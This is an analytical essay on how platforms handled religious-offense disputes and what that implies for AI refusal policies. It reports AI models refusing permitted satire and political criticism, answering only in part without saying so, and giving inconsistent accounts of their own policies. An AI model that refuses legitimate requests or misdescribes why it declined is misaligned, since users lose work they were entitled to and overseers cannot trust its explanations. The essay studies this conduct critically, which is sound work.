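# What religious-offense disputes on online platforms teach about when AI models should refuse

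## What a policy on religious offense has to decide

Religious offense is the hurt or anger that believers feel at expression about what they hold sacred. For about two decades, the companies that run online platforms have had to decide how to handle it. Users posted videos, cartoons and jokes that believers found insulting, governments demanded their removal, and free-expression groups objected when the companies complied. Companies that build AI models now face a similar problem, because people ask language models to explain religions, make fun of them, depict their founders and attack them. A refusal policy determines which of those requests the model should carry out.

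The Oversight Board, the panel of outside experts that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, urges AI companies to learn from what social media and search companies went through over the last twenty years (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The Board tested requests for political criticism but none about religion, so applying its advice to religious offense is an inference. That inference is shaky in places because a model does a different job from a platform.

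### Offense, blasphemy and incitement

In Burma, a New Zealander and two Burmese men received two and a half years in prison for promoting a bar with an advertisement that showed the Buddha wearing headphones, according to *The global extent of laws against apostasy and blasphemy*, a page from APPG FoRB, a group of British parliamentarians concerned with freedom of religion. The picture threatened nobody, which makes this a plain case of religious offense.

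A blasphemy law punishes insults to a deity, prophet, scripture or religious feeling. Article 148 of Russia's Criminal Code, for instance, criminalizes "insulting the religious feelings of believers". Schexnaydre (2025) calls that standard vague and undefined in *Prosecuting Blasphemy in Russia*, a paper for the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. The test depends on how other people feel, so a writer can't be sure beforehand whether a joke breaks the law.

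Incitement is advocacy of hatred that calls for, or is likely to produce, discrimination, hostility or violence against people. A post telling readers to burn down the mosque in their town is incitement whether or not it mentions Islam. People who take offense can also commit incitement. The Oversight Board's examples of posts that urge or incite violence include one that accused a Pakistani election candidate of blasphemy.

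Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit incitement, while the UN's 2012 Rabat Plan of Action calls on them to repeal their blasphemy laws. The plan also guides states on how to prohibit incitement without restricting legitimate expression, and courts, regulators and companies now widely use its six-factor threshold, the Rabat test. Humanists International (2026) reports that the Glion Recommendations repeat the call to repeal blasphemy laws and apply the Rabat framework to social media and AI. The Swiss foreign ministry, the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 and the UN human rights office wrote the recommendations after a workshop in April 2026.

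The number of countries with blasphemy laws depends on which laws one counts. The newest figures come from the 2025 edition of the *Freedom of Thought Report*, an annual survey by Humanists International, the umbrella body for humanist and atheist groups. Humanists UK's *‘Traditional values’ and ‘religious freedom’ used to erode human rights* (2026) reports that survey's count of 65 countries where people can go to prison for blasphemy and 12 where they can be sentenced to death for blasphemy or apostasy (leaving a religion). The previous edition counted at least 89 countries with blasphemy laws, covering 57 percent of the world's population, according to Humanists International's *New report exposes the scale of blasphemy laws worldwide* (2025). That count was higher because it included laws against "hurting religious sentiments," which governments often pass to curb violence between communities.

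So the gap between 89 and 65 doesn't indicate a wave of repeals. Humanists International also campaigns against these laws, which is a reason to check its figures against another source. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* found such laws or policies in 79 of the 198 countries and territories it studied, defining blasphemy as speech or actions contemptuous of God or of people or objects considered sacred. That figure is older but in the same range. The wider count of 89 is probably more useful for someone writing a refusal policy, since a government can base a demand on a law that carries only a fine.

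### Who takes part in a dispute

A typical dispute has three parties: the believers who take offense, governments, and the speakers along with their defenders. Some believers want the material removed, some want an apology, and some only want to say that it hurt. Governments may be enforcing a blasphemy law, trying to prevent a riot, or using either as a pretext for silencing a critic. In 2012, several governments put pressure on YouTube over a video that mocked the Prophet Muhammad.

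Many people whose speech offends believers come from the community they criticize. Mubarak Bala, a former president of the Humanist Association of Nigeria, spent more than four years in prison for blasphemy (Humanists International, 2026). Members of minority faiths can break blasphemy laws just by stating beliefs that the majority finds insulting. A policy that tries to protect "believers" by refusing whatever offends them therefore has to specify which believers it protects.

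### How a model comes to refuse

Developers and operators both influence what a model refuses. The developer trains the model and sets its general rules. An operator is a business or institution that builds a service on the model, such as a homework helper or a bank's chat window, and can add its own rules. Refusal here means any failure to do what the user asked, whether the model openly declines or answers a different request without saying so.

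Refusals can begin in training. A model first learns from a large amount of text, and the developer then trains it to favor some kinds of answers over others. If the text or the later feedback treats a subject as dangerous, the model may learn to avoid it even though the developer never wrote a rule about it.

Developers also write rules down, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that hard rules apply to everyone, while defaults are starting points that an operator or user can change. When instructions conflict, the model should follow the one with more authority, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* give the order as root, system, developer, user, guideline. (OpenAI calls the operator the "developer.") So a user's request to be insulted for fun should normally override a low-ranking default against abuse, but a request for help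 with a bomb fails because a hard rule forbids it.

OpenAI describes its hard rules as mostly prohibitions on conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks or direct physical harm, violate laws, or undermine the order of authority. It adds that it limits intellectual freedom only where it thinks this necessary. A joke about a prophet that merely offends people could fit this description only by violating laws, as it would in dozens of countries. The passage does not specify whose laws count. Other companies face the same question. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, like OpenAI, all tell their users not to violate local laws.

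The operator of a Sunday-school app might tell the model to avoid satire altogether, while the operator of a comedy site might ask for as much of it as possible. Operators can easily add a restriction, but the Board warns that they may find it much harder to override a limit that the developer has built into the model.

Finally, filters are separate programs that check a request or an answer and can block it. The Board's experiment helps separate their effect from the model's own behavior. The Board accessed ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off those services' content filters, and told each model to follow the user's instructions exactly. The models still refused about a third of the requests for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in five countries that enforce laws against such criticism. Because the filters were off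 and no operator rules applied, those refusals almost certainly came from the models. The Board could not tell whether the cause was training data, later training or a deliberate restriction.

Asking a model about its policy does not settle what the policy is. In the experiment, some models' responses cited a general policy against criticizing named world leaders, such as Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia, but the same models then wrote the same flyer about Donald Trump without mentioning any policy. The Board advises treating such explanations as clues at best.

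The written rules also don't describe exactly what a model does. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the document, can teach behavior that contradicts it, and can never cover every situation. The document also keeps changing. OpenAI's notes list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026, and Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a page that collects such announcements, lists another on October 29, 2026. Anyone judging a refusal policy needs to look at both the rules and the model's answers, and to record the date of each.

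### Hosting and generating

A platform moderator reviews a post that already exists, with an account history, comments and a share count, and can often see where the anger is coming from. A model gets a request, usually from one person in a private conversation, and writes the words itself before anyone knows where they will appear. OpenAI gives this lack of context as a reason for having specific rules, saying its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". The next few paragraphs draw lessons from the difference between moderators and models, but these are inferences that no platform case has tested.

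A model deciding whether to refuse lacks some of the evidence a platform relies on. The criteria in the Rabat test include the speaker's standing and how far the words have spread, both of which a platform can look up. A model can ask the user what the text is for, but it has no good way to check the answer.

A policy also has to decide how much harm a refusal does. The Board argues that refusals by models deserve more concern than removals by platforms, because many products may run on one model. A restriction built into that model can suppress a whole category of expression in all of them at once, with little sign to users that this has happened. A single refusal does little harm, since a user who is denied a limerick can still write one or try another model, whereas removing a video takes the audience from the speaker and the video from the audience. But a policy applies to millions of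 requests, and at that scale the Board's argument is stronger.

Platforms and AI developers also have different tools. A platform can leave a post up and watch what happens, or block it in one country while keeping it available elsewhere (geo-blocking). A developer cannot recall a text once the user has copied it. This is a reason for some caution when a text could get people hurt. It is a weaker reason for caution about offense, because anything the user wants to publish still has to go through a platform, newspaper or printer with its own rules.

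A policy also has to account for authorship. In 2012 YouTube could say that somebody else had made the video. A developer can't say the same about a mocking poem its own model wrote, and angry readers may well treat the company as the speaker. One of the three goals OpenAI lists for its Model Spec is to maintain its "license to operate". That goal is understandable, but it protects the company rather than believers or users, and a developer that refuses for this reason should not present the refusal as protection from harm.

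Some models do reply in public, such as xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users on the social network X. In 2025 a Turkish court ordered some of Grok's replies blocked. Such replies have a large, visible audience from the start, and the company whose model wrote them may also host them. Much the same is true of any service that publishes a model's output with no person in between. The platform cases are a much closer guide to these public uses than to private chats.

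### Explaining, writing and declining

Suppose a user asks a model for a limerick mocking the Catholic doctrine that bread and wine become the body and blood of Christ. The model can write the limerick, decline, or instead explain what the doctrine holds, why people have mocked it and why Catholics may find the mockery painful.

Whether an explanation counts as a refusal depends on the request. An explanation of why the joke offends people fully answers a student who asked about that, but it is a refusal if the user asked for a limerick, however polite and informative it is. The Oversight Board scored its results this way, counting a satirical poem as a refusal if it contained no criticism and mentioned no bad trait or action of the target. Counting a poem as a refusal means only that the user did not get what they asked for, and leaves open whether the model was right.

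The distinction matters more as flat refusals become rarer. In September 2025 OpenAI changed its preferred style to what it calls safe completion, in which the model helps as much as it can within a safety limit. By that October, the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) had the model follow instructions except in specific categories requiring "refusal or safe completion". A partial answer is often more useful than none, but it is harder to spot in a test than a refusal. A model might write sharp jokes about one religion and gentle ones about another without ever refusing a request.

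### The order of the decisions

The order in which a developer takes these questions affects the answers. A government that wants something gone will often describe offense as danger, and a developer that has not yet judged the danger for itself is poorly placed to disagree. The record of what platforms did in earlier crises supplies most of the evidence, so it comes before any of the decisions. After that the questions run as follows:

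1. Is the request aimed at a religion (its doctrines, texts and revered figures) or at the people who follow it?
2. Could the result contribute to violence, and if so, would the violence come from people whom the words urge on, or from people who object to them?
3. Has a government demanded a limit, and does its law apply to this user?
4. Does the user's country or language, or the kind of service, change the answer?
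5. Should the model explain, write what the user asked for, or decline?
6. Does the model give the same answer when only the name of the religion changes?

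## What platforms did when religious content caused a crisis

*Innocence of Muslims* is a 14-minute video that mocks the Prophet Muhammad. The 2012 dispute over it is probably the best-documented case of a platform making decisions about religious offense while people were dying. Google, which owns YouTube, left the video up in most of the world, blocked it in some countries, and later removed it everywhere when a US court ordered it to. Similar disputes took place in Pakistan and Turkey between 2010 and 2016. Together, these cases include most of the ways a company can respond when believers or governments want material removed.

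### From an obscure trailer to protests

Nakoula Basseley Nakoula, a Coptic Christian from Egypt who lived near Los Angeles, recruited actors with a casting notice that described a desert adventure film. He then had lines about Islam dubbed over their speech without telling them. The trailer shows Muslims looting and burning the property of Egyptian Christians while the police stand by. It then portrays Muhammad as a womanizer, a child molester and a bloodthirsty thug.

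A user called "sam bacile" uploaded the trailer to YouTube on July 1, 2012, according to a Los Angeles Times timeline, and it stayed obscure for two months. An Arabic-dubbed version appeared on September 4. The next day Morris Sadek, an Egyptian Christian activist in the United States, promoted it on his blog and Twitter in connection with an anti-Islam event that Florida pastor Terry Jones was hosting on September 11. An Egyptian daily ran three paragraphs about the "shocking" film on September 6, but the story stayed off the front pages, according to The Nation's *What's Behind the US Embassy Protests in Egypt*.

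Then Khaled Abdullah, a preacher with a show on the Egyptian religious channel Al-Nas, aired a clip to condemn it, probably on September 9. The Nation gives that date, as does Nada's *Part II*, a survey of what religious leaders said about the film. The Los Angeles Times gives September 8, but the Columbia Journalism Review quotes an article that puts the broadcast on a Sunday, which was the 9th.

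The hosts of the broadcast that did most to spread the video in Egypt detested the video. Abdullah saw the risk and said on air that some people would accuse the show of inciting violence against Copts, and his co-host pointed out that the Coptic Church had condemned the film, according to *Anti-US outrage over video began with Christian activist's call to reporter*.

The video's content hardly changed between July and September. It acquired a translation, a promoter and a television audience, and a model asked to help with the script in July could not have foreseen any of them. (People now give models translation jobs like the Arabic dubbing, so a model could contribute to a dispute like this one without writing a word of the original.)

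On September 11, 2012, protesters climbed over the walls of the US embassy in Cairo. That night armed men attacked the US diplomatic mission in Benghazi, Libya, and Ambassador Christopher Stevens and three other Americans died. Within a week the anger had spread to more than twenty countries, according to Herdict's *Google, countries restrict access to controversial anti-Islam video* (2012). By the end of the month more than 50 people had died in the unrest, 23 of them in Pakistan.

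### Whether the video caused the Benghazi attack

The Obama administration first described the Benghazi attack as a spontaneous protest against the video. Officials corrected this account days later, but it had already become an issue in the presidential election (MPR News, *Benghazi attack was preventable, Senate panel says*, 2014).

There was no protest in Benghazi before the attack. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that analysts had relied on weak evidence. A later CIA review cited eleven reports that had pointed to a protest, including six press articles and two public statements by Ansar al-Sharia, a militant group some of whose members were among the attackers. On September 18 the FBI and CIA reviewed security-camera footage that showed no protest. The House intelligence committee also concluded that "There was no protest," according to HSDL's *Final Benghazi Report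 of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence*.

The attackers' motives are harder to establish. A New York Times investigation concluded that anger at the video had fueled the attack and found no evidence that al-Qaeda was involved (Malay Mail, 2013), but the Senate committee named affiliates of al-Qaeda's North African branch among the participants. The committee also cited intelligence suggesting that the attackers probably planned the attack quickly, after that day's protests in Cairo against the video. It listed motivation among the things investigators still didn't know.

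The evidence is mixed on whether the video motivated Ahmed Abu Khattala, a suspect whom US forces captured in 2014. On the night of the attack, he told other Libyans that he was avenging an insult to Islam, according to a Times report quoted by HuffPost (2014). *Khattala's Fervor, Not Video, Behind Benghazi* (Spak, 2014) reports that prosecutors attributed his actions to extremist ideology and did not mention the video. They alleged that he had complained about the American presence in Benghazi days before the attack.

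Both accounts can be true, since the video could have prompted a man who already wanted to attack Americans to act. Most likely, the video affected when the attack happened, and perhaps who joined it, but would not have caused it on its own. Whether the attack would have happened without the video is still a guess.

Google had to act long before any of this came out. According to Spiro, in *Libya Killings and Speech Labels*, it told the Times that it had blocked the video in response to the violence that killed the four Americans. That explanation assumed the video and the attack were linked, and investigators were still arguing about whether they were two years later. An AI developer that restricts a subject during a crisis will probably have equally poor information, which is a reason to make the restriction easy to undo.

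### Google's four decisions

Google first decided that the video broke none of YouTube's rules. YouTube's guidelines banned hate speech, defined as content promoting hatred "against members of a protected group," and Google judged that the video attacked Islam rather than Muslims. Timberg (2012), in *Google's anti-Muslim video restriction and speech control*, also counted eight reasons in the guidelines for removing a video, and inciting riots was not among them.

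On September 12, Google blocked the video in Egypt and Libya anyway, as The Forward's *YouTube Blocks Anti-Islam Movie in Egypt, Libya* reported that day. Google apparently had no legal order from either country. Egypt had asked only for a review of whether the video met YouTube's guidelines, according to Index on Censorship, a free-expression group. Google called the blocks temporary and cited the "very difficult situation" in both countries.

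For the first 24 hours, YouTube told Egyptian users that it had blocked the video because of a legal request. Google later called this message an error, according to Global Voices' *In Censoring Anti-Islam Video, Did Google Do the Right Thing?* The error was serious because it led Egyptians to think their own government had used the law to block the video, when an American company had made the choice.

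Google also blocked the video in India and Indonesia, where it did have legal grounds because both governments had told YouTube that the video broke their laws. *Google says it won't take down anti-Muslim clip* (Miga, 2012) quotes the company's September 14 statement, which gives illegality as the reason for blocking the video in these two countries and "very sensitive situations" for Egypt and Libya.

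More legal demands followed. On September 20, Singapore's media regulator at the time, the MDA, announced that it had directed Google to restrict the video, saying the video incited "religious hatred, strife or intolerance" and broke the country's laws (MDA, 2012). Google was still considering the request then and later complied.

Google seems to have granted only about half of the requests to block the video locally. In its own *Transparency Report* (Infantino, 2013), the company says it received inquiries from 20 countries. Australia, Egypt and the United States asked only for a review, according to Index on Censorship, and the others asked for local blocks. Google restricted the video under local law in eight countries: India, Indonesia, Jordan, Malaysia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Turkey.

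One reason may have been YouTube's procedure for handling blocking requests. The Los Angeles Times' *More countries push to block YouTube over anti-Islam video* reported that YouTube said it acted on a valid court order or official notice only in countries where it ran a local version of the site. Governments elsewhere could ask for a block, but the procedure gave them no way to get one.

After the White House asked YouTube to review whether the video violated its terms of use, Google repeated that it did not and declined to take it down worldwide.

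Accounts differ on whether the White House made its request before Google blocked the video in Egypt and Libya on Wednesday, September 12. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that officials made the request on Friday, September 14. Timberg dates the first contact to Tuesday, September 11, and reports that government and company officials agree Google made its own decision afterwards. Both accounts could be right if the White House first contacted Google on Tuesday and spoke publicly about it on Friday. In that case, Google blocked the video a day after hearing from the White House, which explains why critics were suspicious. Google denied that the request was the reason for the blocks, and no public evidence contradicts the denial.

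### Criticism and defense of the voluntary blocks

Most of the criticism was about Egypt and Libya, where no law had required Google to act. In The Nation's *Why YouTube Is Wrong to Censor the Anti-Islam Video*, Jillian York of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said that restricting access only for Egyptians and Libyans "reeks of paternalism." The article itself argued that companies should avoid appearing to reward violent mobs or autocratic governments with censorship. It added that deciding country by country tempts companies to restrict speech where it is already most at risk.

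Andrew McLaughlin, who had worked on such policies at Google before joining the White House, told NPR in an interview carried by WUNC that he would normally have expected the company to wait for an official directive or a court order. He warned that people who see a threat of riots succeed may threaten riots again, a problem known as the heckler's veto. In *A new argument for censorship?*, Reidy (2012) also objected that Google had acted without a court order.

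Other critics worried about who was making the decision. The law professor Tim Wu told Timberg that Google had more power over the matter than either the Egyptian or the US government. Egyptian users could not vote on Google's decision or challenge it in court.

Google defended the blocks as an exception for two dangerous places and said that its approach was consistent with principles it had set out in 2007. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told NPR that it was hard to second-guess Google given the violence, and that the company was right to keep the video up everywhere else. This kept violent protesters in two countries from deciding what the whole world could watch. Afghanistan had just moved to ban YouTube altogether, and McLaughlin himself thought that blocking one video might keep the rest of the site available in Egypt and Libya.

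Spiro, a law professor, found the targeted block hard to argue with "if it stops a lot of senseless violence and dangerous instability." A reader commented that Spiro should prove the violence would have been worse without the block. Nobody has proved this, and the circumstances suggest that the blocks had little effect. Egyptian television had already shown the clip, and the anger no longer depended on YouTube. The Los Angeles Times reported that within a week an Egyptian lawyer was suing to have all of YouTube blocked, complaining that at least 50 other videos with clips from the film were still online.

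Pakistani authorities had blocked all of YouTube by September 17, but the country's deadliest riots over the video still came on September 21. The riots might have been worse without the block. But a company that restricts speech to prevent violence should be able to explain how the restriction would prevent it, and in this case most of the audience had other ways to hear about the video.

### The copyright order and its reversal

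YouTube removed *Innocence of Muslims* worldwide for about fifteen months, for a reason unrelated to blasphemy or riots. Cindy Lee Garcia had earned $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. She appears in the finished trailer for about five seconds, with her line dubbed over so that she asks whether Muhammad was a child molester. She received death threats, and an Egyptian cleric called for the killing of everyone involved in the film.

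Garcia asked Google eight times to take the video down, then sued in September 2012, arguing that she held a copyright in her own performance. A federal district court in California refused to order the removal. A panel of the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit voted two to one to order Google to take the video down. It issued the order on February 19, 2014, but kept it secret for a week so that people wouldn't rush to copy the video first (Reidy, 2014, *US court orders Google to remove Innocence of Muslims film from YouTube*). Google complied but said it would appeal. It argued that people who regretted appearing in films could now flood services with similar demands, and that removing the video might amount to tampering with the historical record.

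A larger Ninth Circuit panel of eleven judges reheard the case. In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), dated May 18, it upheld the district court's original refusal, which ended the takedown order. Judge Margaret McKeown wrote for the majority that the order had suppressed "a politically significant film" based on a "dubious and unprecedented" copyright theory, according to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit reverses decision requiring Google to remove Islam video from YouTube* (2015).

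Garcia had a much stronger personal grievance than most people who request removals, since Nakoula had deceived her and put her in danger. But the removal she sought also took the video away from journalists, historians and everyone else. A general copyright rule had produced the worldwide removal that several governments had wanted and failed to get. The case is only an analogy for AI developers, but it suggests checking how neutral-sounding rules affect religious speech. A ban on imitating real people, for instance, could block satire of living clerics.

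### Pakistan, 2010 to 2016

Pakistan's best-known dispute with Facebook began in April 2010, when the American cable channel Comedy Central censored an episode of *South Park* after people threatened its creators over their depiction of Muhammad. The Seattle cartoonist Molly Norris responded with a drawing proposing that everybody draw Muhammad on May 20. Facebook users set up a page for the event, and Pakistani users asked Facebook to remove it.

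Facebook left the page up. On May 19 the Lahore High Court ordered a ban, and Pakistan blocked all of Facebook. Some Pakistanis launched a Muslim-oriented alternative, MillatFacebook, which attracted about 4,300 users in its first days. At the end of May a court told the government to restore access. As a result of Facebook's decision, its Pakistani users lost the entire service, though for less than two weeks.

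YouTube's refusal to remove *Innocence of Muslims* had far worse consequences for users in Pakistan. According to Herdict, Pakistan blocked individual copies of the video on September 14, 2012, and the entire site by September 17. The prime minister ordered the site to stay blocked until the "blasphemous material" was removed. YouTube had no local version for Pakistan at the time, so the Pakistani government could not use the procedure that led to narrow blocks in India and Indonesia.

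The ban stayed in place after Google removed the video worldwide in February 2014. Shahzad Ahmed, a Pakistani campaigner for internet freedom, said the government had no excuse left. He told reporters that the ban had more to do with the government's wish to impose "censorship, content filtering and moral policing," according to Reidy. His organization, Bytes for All, had already challenged the filtering in the Lahore High Court, which held 14 hearings in 2013 before referring the case to a larger bench.

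The ban lasted almost two more years, until January 2016. Pakistan lifted it after Google launched a local version of YouTube and the telecommunications regulator gained a way to ask Google to block material inside the country. By then the Ninth Circuit had also lifted its order against the video. This sequence at least partly supports Ahmed's view, since the government kept the site blocked while the video was gone and reopened it once it could make requests about future videos. A company that removes one item to end a ban may find that the government wanted something broader.

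Twitter took a different course in May 2014, when Pakistan's telecommunications regulator asked it to block posts and accounts that the regulator considered blasphemous or unethical, including drawings of Muhammad and pictures of burning Qurans. Twitter withheld them in Pakistan and left them visible everywhere else. In June it restored them, explaining that it had reexamined the requests and that the Pakistani authorities had not provided further clarification. Pakistan did not ban Twitter in response.

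Twitter could easily reverse its decision because it had kept the posts and hidden them only in Pakistan. The reversal suggests that Twitter had complied too quickly. If the requests were too unclear to justify a block in June, they were probably too unclear in May. For several weeks, Pakistani users couldn't see posts that Twitter later decided they should be able to see.

### Facebook in Turkey after the Charlie Hebdo attack

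In January 2015, gunmen killed staff at *Charlie Hebdo*, a French satirical newspaper that had published cartoons of Muhammad. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, responded with a post supporting free speech. He wrote that Facebook follows each country's laws but never lets one country "dictate what people can share across the world," according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook censors Mohammed pages despite "Je suis Charlie" support* (2015).

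Just over two weeks later, a court in Gölbaşı, near Ankara, ordered Facebook to block pages that insulted Muhammad. The court acted at a prosecutor's request and threatened to cut off all of Facebook if the company did not comply (PhillyVoice, *Turkish court orders Facebook to block pages insulting Mohammad*, 2015). Facebook had good reason to believe the threat, because Turkey had shut off both YouTube and Twitter the year before, after leaked recordings suggested corruption among people close to President Erdoğan (*Turkish court orders Facebook pages blocked*, 2015).

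Facebook complied with the court order within about a day, blocking content only in Turkey. Accounts differ on how much it blocked. GigaLaw's *Facebook Blocks Access to Anti-Muhammad Pages in Turkey* (2015) mentions "a number of pages," citing a Facebook employee and the Turkish state broadcaster. CIO's *Facebook blocks content in Turkey deemed insulting to the Prophet Muhammad* (2015) cites a source at the company who said the material was on a single page, and PhillyVoice also reports one page. All the sources were anonymous or second-hand. The smaller figure seems more likely, since two accounts agree on it and the broadcaster may have been describing what the court ordered rather than what Facebook did.

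Facebook stayed online in Turkey. Critics accused Zuckerberg of hypocrisy, but the block was consistent with the wording of his post because people outside Turkey could still see the material. That wording gave much less protection to people inside Turkey, whose government could still decide what they saw.

### What each tool cost, and its equivalent in a model

Refusing a demand led to a ban of less than two weeks in one Pakistani case and more than three years in another, so a company can't reliably predict the consequences of refusing. Geo-blocking kept services running in Turkey and in most of the countries that demanded it in 2012. It did not satisfy everyone, and users in the country concerned lost access to the blocked content, including those who disagreed with their government. Five cases are too few to say which tool works best, especially since three are from Pakistan.

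None of these sources discusses language models, so the last column of the table is an inference. For a model, the closest equivalent to leaving a post up is writing what the user asked for. A developer can imitate a geo-block by applying a rule or filter only to users in one country, but the developer has to know where each user is, and someone elsewhere can generate the text and send it to people in that country.

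A refusal trained into a model resembles worldwide removal, because it applies in every country. It is also harder to reverse than any of the blocks in these cases. Twitter could restore hidden posts by changing a setting, but a developer may have to retrain the model and then test whether the refusal is gone. So if a developer restricts a model during a crisis, a separate filter with an end date would be closer to what Google did in Egypt and Libya than retraining would.

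| Tool | Where companies used it | What it cost | Nearest equivalent in a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the material up | YouTube in most of the world in 2012; Facebook in 2010 | Continued offense to believers, and pressure from governments | Write what the user asked for, although the developer's model is now the author |
| Geo-block | YouTube in Egypt, Libya and eight other countries; Twitter in Pakistan; Facebook in Turkey | Local users lost the material, sometimes without any legal order, and copies still circulated | A rule or filter for users in one country; partial, because text crosses borders easily |
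| Remove worldwide | YouTube under the US copyright order, 2014 to 2015 | Everyone lost access, including journalists and historians, and Pakistan's ban continued anyway | A refusal trained into the model, or a hard rule for all users; difficult to notice and slow to reverse |
| Accept a ban of the whole service | Facebook in Pakistan in 2010; YouTube in Pakistan, 2012 to 2016 | Local users lost everything on the service, for anything from days to years | Decline the demand and risk losing the country; users there would also lose help unrelated to religion |

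## Separating criticism of a religion from attacks on its followers

An AI model should first identify the target of a request. The target may be a doctrine such as reincarnation, a sacred figure or object such as the Buddha or a copy of the Quran, or the living people who practice the religion. International human-rights law gives people considerable protection from hatred but gives doctrines, founders and books almost none of their own. YouTube relied on the same distinction in 2012 when it judged that *Innocence of Muslims* attacked Islam rather than Muslims. Many believers reject the distinction, and some courts and governments side with them.

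### What the Covenant protects

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that the United Nations adopted in 1966, gives everyone the right to seek, receive and share "information and ideas of all kinds". A state may restrict that right only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals. These grounds do not include preventing hurt feelings. Article 20 requires states to ban incitement to national, racial or religious hatred.

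The article is concerned with harms such as discrimination and violence, which happen to people, not doctrines. "Religious hatred" is therefore better read here as hatred of a religion's followers, although the phrase could also mean hatred of the religion itself.

The Human Rights Committee, the expert panel that monitors the Covenant, applied these articles to blasphemy in its 2011 General Comment 34. Under paragraph 48, laws against showing disrespect for a religion, including blasphemy laws, are incompatible with the Covenant unless they target the incitement described in Article 20. Even then, they must meet Article 19's conditions. They can't favor one religion over another or believers over nonbelievers, and governments can't use them to punish criticism of religious leaders or commentary on doctrine.

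Under these rules, states must ban a small class of speech, may restrict a larger class if they have a good reason, and must leave everything else alone, including most speech that causes religious offense.

Not all governments accept this. General comments carry authority but do not bind states as the treaty does, and a government could argue that its blasphemy law protects public morals, which Article 19 lists as a ground for restricting speech. In *Justifying blasphemy laws*, Neville Cox assesses whether the committee was right to rule out every such law that doesn't prevent incitement. The UN Secretary-General has supported the committee, reaffirming in a 2024 report that blasphemy laws are incompatible with human rights, according to Humanists UK's *Choose human rights, not blasphemy laws* (2024).

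The Covenant binds states, so a company doesn't break it when its model refuses to write a joke. But a developer can follow the Covenant's order of reasoning by first assuming that people may say something and then asking what harm to a person would justify stopping them.

### The case for protecting sacred things

In 1985 an arts association in Innsbruck, Austria, planned six showings of *Das Liebeskonzil*, a film that portrays God as senile, Jesus as mentally deficient and Mary as lustful. The local Catholic diocese asked prosecutors to act, and a court ordered the film's seizure the day before the first showing. The association complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which hears cases against states that have signed the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994), the Court ruled six to three that Austria had not violated the association's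 freedom of expression.

The majority accepted that believers must put up with criticism, and even with people spreading doctrines hostile to their faith, but it objected to the manner of the criticism. It held that speakers have a duty to avoid expressions that are "gratuitously offensive to others" and add nothing to public debate. The judges also thought that some ways of attacking a belief could, in extreme cases, inhibit people from holding or expressing it. If that is right, severe ridicule threatens believers' own freedom, which is more serious than hurting their feelings. The Court left much of the judgment to the Austrian authorities because they knew local conditions, including that 87 percent of people in the region were Catholic.

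The Court went further in *Case of E.S. v. Austria* (2018). In 2009 a woman gave public seminars on Islam at an institute run by Austria's right-wing Freedom Party. She suggested that Muhammad was a paedophile, citing accounts of his marriage to Aisha, and an Austrian court fined her 480 euros for disparaging religious doctrines. The European judges unanimously found the fine acceptable. They agreed with the Austrian courts that her statements lacked a sufficient factual basis and were not a serious contribution to a debate about child marriage. They also accepted that an abusive attack on the Prophet could stir up prejudice and endanger religious peace. The risk of prejudice is probably the best argument for protecting sacred figures, because it concerns harm to living people. Listeners who learn contempt for a founder may come to feel it for the followers.

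Between 1999 and 2010, members of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation won a series of United Nations resolutions against "defamation of religions", which treated religions themselves as entitled to state protection from insult. Support declined, and in 2011 the Human Rights Council instead adopted Resolution 16/18 by consensus. It condemned intolerance, discrimination and violence against *persons* because of their religion or belief.

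The older argument returned in 2023, after an Iraqi refugee burned pages of the Quran outside Stockholm's main mosque. Pakistan and its allies proposed a resolution, and the Council adopted it by 28 votes to 12, with seven abstentions. China's ambassador cited rising Islamophobia and repeated desecrations in support, according to Africanews' *UN Human Rights Council condemns the burning of the Koran* (2023). The supporters' case is stronger for a burning outside a mosque than for a book or a lecture, because the refugee chose a place where worshippers would be, and burning a page gives them no argument to answer.

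The UN Human Rights Council's resolution *Countering religious hatred constituting incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence* (2023) is inconsistent about intent. One paragraph calls for a ban on burning holy books "with the intent to incite discrimination, hostility or violence", which adds little to Article 20. Another condemns the recent burnings as religious hatred without mentioning intent. Humanists International's *UN passes contested resolution condemning “desecration of sacred books and religious symbols”* (2023) objects that the text equates all desecration with religious hatred. That is a fair reading of the condemnation, but it leaves out the paragraph on intent.

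Many of the countries that declined to support the UN Human Rights Council's resolution deplored the Koran burnings but feared that the resolution encroached on free speech, according to Al-Monitor's *UN Rights Council condemns Koran burnings despite splits* (2023). One critic of the vote, quoted in World Religion News' *Quran Burnings Prompt U.N. Human Rights Body to Urge Increased Action*, did not accept that attacks on religious texts are "by definition" advocacy of hatred. People can condemn an act without wanting to ban it, and a model can similarly tell a user that a joke is cruel and still write it.

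Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017, but after a summer of Quran burnings in 2023 the government proposed a new offense, which parliament passed that December by 94 votes to 77. The law bans treating the scriptures of recognized religions "improperly", for instance by burning or tearing them, in public or with the intention of spreading the images. It carries a maximum penalty of two years in prison and exempts artworks in which the act is a minor part. The government justified the law mainly by the threat of terrorism and the damage to Denmark's foreign relations. Opponents replied that Denmark was letting people who threatened violence decide what Danes could do.

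The Danish law covers what people do to a book and leaves them free to criticize or mock what the book says, so it has little bearing on text from a model. Judging by its wording, it probably doesn't cover a generated picture of a burning Quran either, since nobody has damaged a real copy. The law deliberately excludes satire, so it doesn't support a developer's decision to have a model refuse satire of the Quran.

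### Offense and dignity

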